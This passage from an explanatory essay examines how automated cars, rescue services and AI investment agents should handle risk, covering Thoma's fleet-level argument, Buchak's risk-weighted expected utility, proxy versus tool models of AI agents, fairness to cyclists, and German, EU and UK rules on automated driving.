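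Staying in the lane causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay in the lane even after reflection, because that rules out killing two people, and thinks this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. If the car acts for its owner, it should therefore be able to make the cautious choice, perhaps through a setting the owner can adjust.

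A designer has to settle many such choices at once. Suppose the same decision applies to 100 rescues or 100,000 lane changes, and the outcomes are independent of one another:

| Policy | Average result | Chance of an unusual total |
|---|---|---|
| Always save one for certain | 100 saved | None |
| Always try to save three | 150 saved | 0.04% chance of fewer than 100 saved |
| Always stay in the lane | 300 deaths | 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 deaths |
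| Always change lanes | 200 deaths | 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths |

Trying to save three does worse only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed, which is as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads 33 or fewer times in 100 tosses. Thoma gives looser figures, "<0.5%" for the rescues and "<0.1%" for the 0.14% in the table, but the differences don't affect her argument. If each driving policy had its own fleet, the fleet that changed lanes would kill more people in only about 1 in 10,000 comparisons.

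Thoma concludes that a high-level agent should make the system risk neutral in each choice, because the total outcome will almost certainly be better. In a shorter version of the argument, she adds that in many areas nobody faced the combined choice before automation. For example, no official could control how thousands of drivers would each react to a stumbling pedestrian.

### When repetition doesn't remove the risk

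The near-certainty depends on how much better the risky option is on average. If the chance of saving three people were only 34%, then after 100 rescues the rescue centre would still have a 46% chance of having saved fewer people than if it had always chosen the certain rescue. That chance would fall to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues, and no centre will face this choice that often.

The outcomes also have to be independent, and cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet misjudges the speed of traffic behind it. Each lane change then has a 5% chance of killing two people, compared with about 0.05% without the fault. The overall chance is still 0.1%, but always changing lanes now leads to about 100 deaths with probability 99% and about 10,000 with probability 1%. A regulator could reasonably prefer the 300 deaths that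 come from staying in the lane, even though always changing lanes leads to 200 on average.

In practice, a company would stop its cars long before 10,000 people had died. A designer who relies on Thoma's argument therefore needs to estimate how often a shared fault could cause harm before anyone noticed it. The problem is more basic for an investment service. A market crash hits all its clients at once, so giving 10,000 clients riskier portfolios doesn't make their combined result almost certain.

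Each person's attitude to risk may matter even when the total benefit across many people is almost certain. Suppose one treatment gives every patient ten healthy years and another gives an even chance of 22 years or none. With 10,000 patients, the second treatment will almost certainly produce more healthy years in total, but each patient gets only one result, and many would rather have the ten years. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, criticises health economists for deferring to people's valuations of health but not to their attitudes to risk. A health service is also a high-level agent, so controlling many choices isn't by itself a reason to ignore what each person wants.

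### Samuelson's repeated bet

Thoma compares her cases to a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. Samuelson had offered his colleagues an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One of them refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred. The rescue case has the same structure, because trying to save three people gains two lives or loses one compared with the certain rescue. The chance of losing money over a hundred bets is therefore also 0.04%.

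Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse one more bet no matter how much he had already won or lost. Then 99 bets are better for him than 100, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. If he maximises expected utility, he must refuse the whole series. Taking 100 bets instead of one makes a loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

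The proof assumes that the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach, which few people would. Someone already $5,000 ahead would probably accept. Thoma doesn't need to settle whether he was consistent, because in her cases different agents make the two choices. A car's owner can refuse one bet and its designer can accept 100,000 without either being inconsistent. But they still disagree about what the car should do, and the owner gains nothing by deferring to the designer, since other cars' choices don't change the odds her own car faces.

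### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The best-known defence of pure risk aversion comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a person has a utility function and also a risk function, r, which determines how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery is

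REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less, and the result equals the average utility of the worse of two independent tries.

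Suppose a rescuer has r(p) = p² and values every life equally. The certain rescue scores 1 and the attempt to save three scores 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she chooses the certain rescue. She would try to save three only if the chance of success were above about 58%.

The same function accounts for the usual answers to Allais's problem. If the utilities of nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2, then:

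| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.990 |
| C: 11% chance of 100 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.012 |
| D: 10% chance of 500 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.020 |

The chooser prefers A to B and D to C. Choosing B over A would lower her worst outcome from 100 million to nothing. The worst outcome of both C and D is nothing, so she has less reason to be cautious when choosing between them. The mathematics of Buchak's theory resembles cumulative prospect theory without a reference point, but Buchak uses it to say what a rational person may do. In a passage that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, she argues that some people care more than others about the worst case because they think securing something moderately good is a better way to meet their aims.

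Staying in the lane in Thoma's lane-change case requires a more unusual attitude to risk. With r(p) = p² and utility falling by 1 for each death, staying scores −0.006 and changing lanes scores −0.004, so even this cautious person changes lanes. Thoma suggested in a talk that giving greater weight to the worst outcomes might keep the car in its lane, but this much extra weight does not. To prefer staying, a driver would have to consider two deaths more than three times as bad as one, if she maximises expected utility, or else overweight the 0.1% chance enormously. Overweighting small chances may be partly a mistake, so the rescue case is better evidence that pure risk aversion can be reasonable.

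A long-standing objection to theories like Buchak's concerns choices made in stages. Suppose the person in the table has an 89% chance of winning 100 million francs at once. Otherwise, she must choose between a sure 100 million and a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Beforehand, she wants to take the sure sum, because that plan amounts to A and planning to gamble amounts to B. But if she reaches the choice, she takes the gamble, because it scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the sure sum scores 1. She knowingly ends up with B, which she considers worse than A, and would have paid someone beforehand to remove the choice.

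She could avoid this by judging whole courses of action and sticking to the best one. However, Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that Buchak's theory would then give roughly the same advice as expected utility theory. In the rescue example, with r(p) = p², a single attempt to save three is worth 0.75, compared with 1 for the certain rescue, but a policy of a hundred attempts is worth about 141.5, compared with 100 for a hundred certain rescues. Thoma also argues that if the person instead judges each choice separately, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

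*Risk Writ Large*, by Thoma and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, raises a related problem. Even with a "sure" 100 million francs, a person's future is uncertain, since she may fall ill or lose the money. According to the paper's abstract, one natural way of including such uncertainty makes the model in Buchak's book risk seeking in Allais's problem. A designer who gave a car a risk function would likewise have to decide whether to apply it to one manoeuvre, one trip or a year of the whole fleet's activity.

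### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk, a designer needs a rule for people whose attitudes she doesn't know. Buchak's Risk Principle is to assume that someone has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless we know otherwise. Buchak infers that, when choosing for a group, we should defer to the most risk-averse of its reasonable members.

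She doesn't derive the principle from anything more basic, but argues that it is part of ordinary morality. If you drive a carpool and find that the back seatbelts don't work, you need everyone's permission to drive them without belts, but you don't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that depriving someone of a chance of something good can also wrong them. If an investment adviser is more cautious than her client, he is less likely to lose his savings but also less likely to make large gains. Treating the possible loss as more important than the missed gain already assumes a good deal of risk aversion, so the principle can't be a neutral default. It is more persuasive for seatbelts than for pensions, perhaps because arriving late is minor compared with a serious injury.

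Philosophers also disagree about how far the principle extends. Some have applied it to decisions that mainly affect future people, and concluded that preventing human extinction is less desirable than it seems, because humanity's survival also carries serious risks. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects to that extension in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. One difficulty is that such decisions also affect how many people will exist, and no known rule for combining people's interests then is compatible with respecting their attitudes to risk.

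### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of the relationship between an AI agent and its user. In the proxy model, the agent represents the user, as an executor represents the person who wrote a will, and should adopt the user's attitude to risk. In the off-the-shelf tool model, the agent is a means of getting good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk or let users choose among a few versions.

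The choice between the models depends partly on whether people value their caution for its own sake. Suppose your financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with your retirement savings and wins, leaving you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If you value caution only as a way to make sure you have enough money, you have lost nothing. If you also care about what risks people take with your savings, you have lost something, and an agent acting for you has a reason to copy your caution.

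Philosophers disagree about what such an agent owes its user. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, asks whether someone choosing for another person may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to that person's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues associate deference with the proxy model and the other two answers with the tool model.

Deference can be difficult even when the agent knows the user's preferences exactly. An investor may want both a comfortable retirement she can be sure of and a portfolio of only safe investments, but such a portfolio will almost certainly leave her with much less money. Clatterbuck and colleagues use figures from the broker Charles Schwab to show how a menu of tools could help. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, whose largest loss was 14.0%,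 and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44.4%. The investor can see the cost of caution before she chooses from the menu, which doesn't include an all-stock portfolio.

Developers can also combine the models, for example by copying a user's attitude only within set limits. The five risk classes that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose fit the tool model. They prefer classes to learning each user's attitude partly because the data are coarse. Perfect measurement would remove that reason, but developers would still have reasons to set limits. For example, a developer might refuse to offer an investment agent that puts everything into lottery tickets, even to someone who sincerely wants one.

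Thoma also thinks it would be unfair to hold owners responsible for a choice that makes sense only for a whole fleet, or to hold designers responsible for the extra deaths that result from copying owners' caution. Companies and regulators often say that designers and users share responsibility. Her argument makes that harder to defend, because in these cases no single policy can be justified from both points of view.

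### People who never chose the system

A pedestrian can't choose a self-driving car's risk setting. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is very risk averse about being late. A car that copied this attitude might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, which would put everyone else in danger.

If all that is at stake for someone is whether she lives or dies, she should prefer the policy that gives her the smaller chance of dying, whatever her attitude to risk. Suppose four residents know that one of them will be in an accident where rescue is certain and the other three will be in an accident where it is not, but they don't know who will be in which. If the rescue centre chooses the certain rescue, each resident has a 25% chance of being saved. If it tries to save the three, each has a 37.5% chance if the attempt succeeds half the time, and a 25.5% chance if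 it succeeds only 34% of the time. All four should therefore want the centre to try to save the three, even if it will only ever make one such choice.

This is a stronger argument against copying a cautious rescuer than Thoma's, because it doesn't rely on repetition. But it works only while people don't know their positions. On the road, cyclists know that they are cyclists. Here are two invented policies for a town with 1,000 cyclists and 100,000 car passengers:

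| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each cyclist's yearly risk of death | 100 in a million | 1.2 in a million |
| Each car passenger's yearly risk of death | 0 | 1.2 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A car that minimises expected deaths follows policy 1 and puts the entire risk on the cyclists. Thoma mentions this problem but sets it aside. Expected utility theory, as designers usually apply it, ranks harming one particular person for certain equally with tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm, though many people consider the coin fairer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Policy 1 would fail this test unless the cyclists got something in return.

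Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person and distributing benefits and burdens among people are closely connected problems. Applying her risk function to shares of the population instead of probabilities gives one possible connection. With r(p) = p², policy 1 counts as a risk of about 2.0 in a million and policy 2 as 1.2 in a million, so policy 2 is better. The function, which puts extra weight on the worst outcome in a lottery, here puts extra weight on the people who face the greatest danger. Measuring passengers' attitudes to risk can't determine how large that weight should be, because that question concerns what the passengers owe to other people.

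### What regulators have chosen

Governments have mostly answered these questions without measuring public preferences. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The rules permit automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. In an unavoidable crash, a car must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. The commission nonetheless said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

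The requirement of a positive balance of risks concerns total risk, which is also what Thoma's high-level agent would consider. The rule about uninvolved people protects individuals whatever the total. The commission based its rules on constitutional principles such as human dignity. These rules conflict with one popular preference, since visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to spare the young over the old. In 2021, Germany passed a law that makes human life the highest priority for driverless cars and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

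An expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on automated vehicles in 2020. Jean-François Bonnefon, who had helped run the Moral Machine, chaired the group, but it didn't turn survey answers into rules. It recommended that no category of road user, such as cyclists, should face a greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional ones. It also recommended that cars handle dilemmas through the way they distribute risk in ordinary driving, instead of through special instructions for crashes. The group wanted the public to help discuss the principles, but it based its recommendations mainly on ethical and legal argument.

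The recommendations aren't binding, but a binding EU regulation followed in 2022. It suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for automated vehicles. That figure comes from accident statistics, so it reflects the risk people already face on the road, whether or not they consider it acceptable.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the existing law on careless driving. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by drink and tiredness, but it doesn't require the fourfold or fivefold improvement that respondents wanted in Liu, Yang and Xu's survey.

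The two aims could conflict in Thoma's lane-change case. If a careful and competent driver would stay in the lane, a car that copied her would cause more deaths over 100,000 such choices than one that changed lanes. The act makes companies, not passengers, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, which somewhat supports judging the fleet as a whole.

The government planned to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027, and announced in 2025 that pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026. That same year, it asked the public and industry for evidence on the safety principles. Parliament had already set the minimum standard, so the responses could inform only the details. They also couldn't measure how much risk the British public would accept, because people chose whether to respond.
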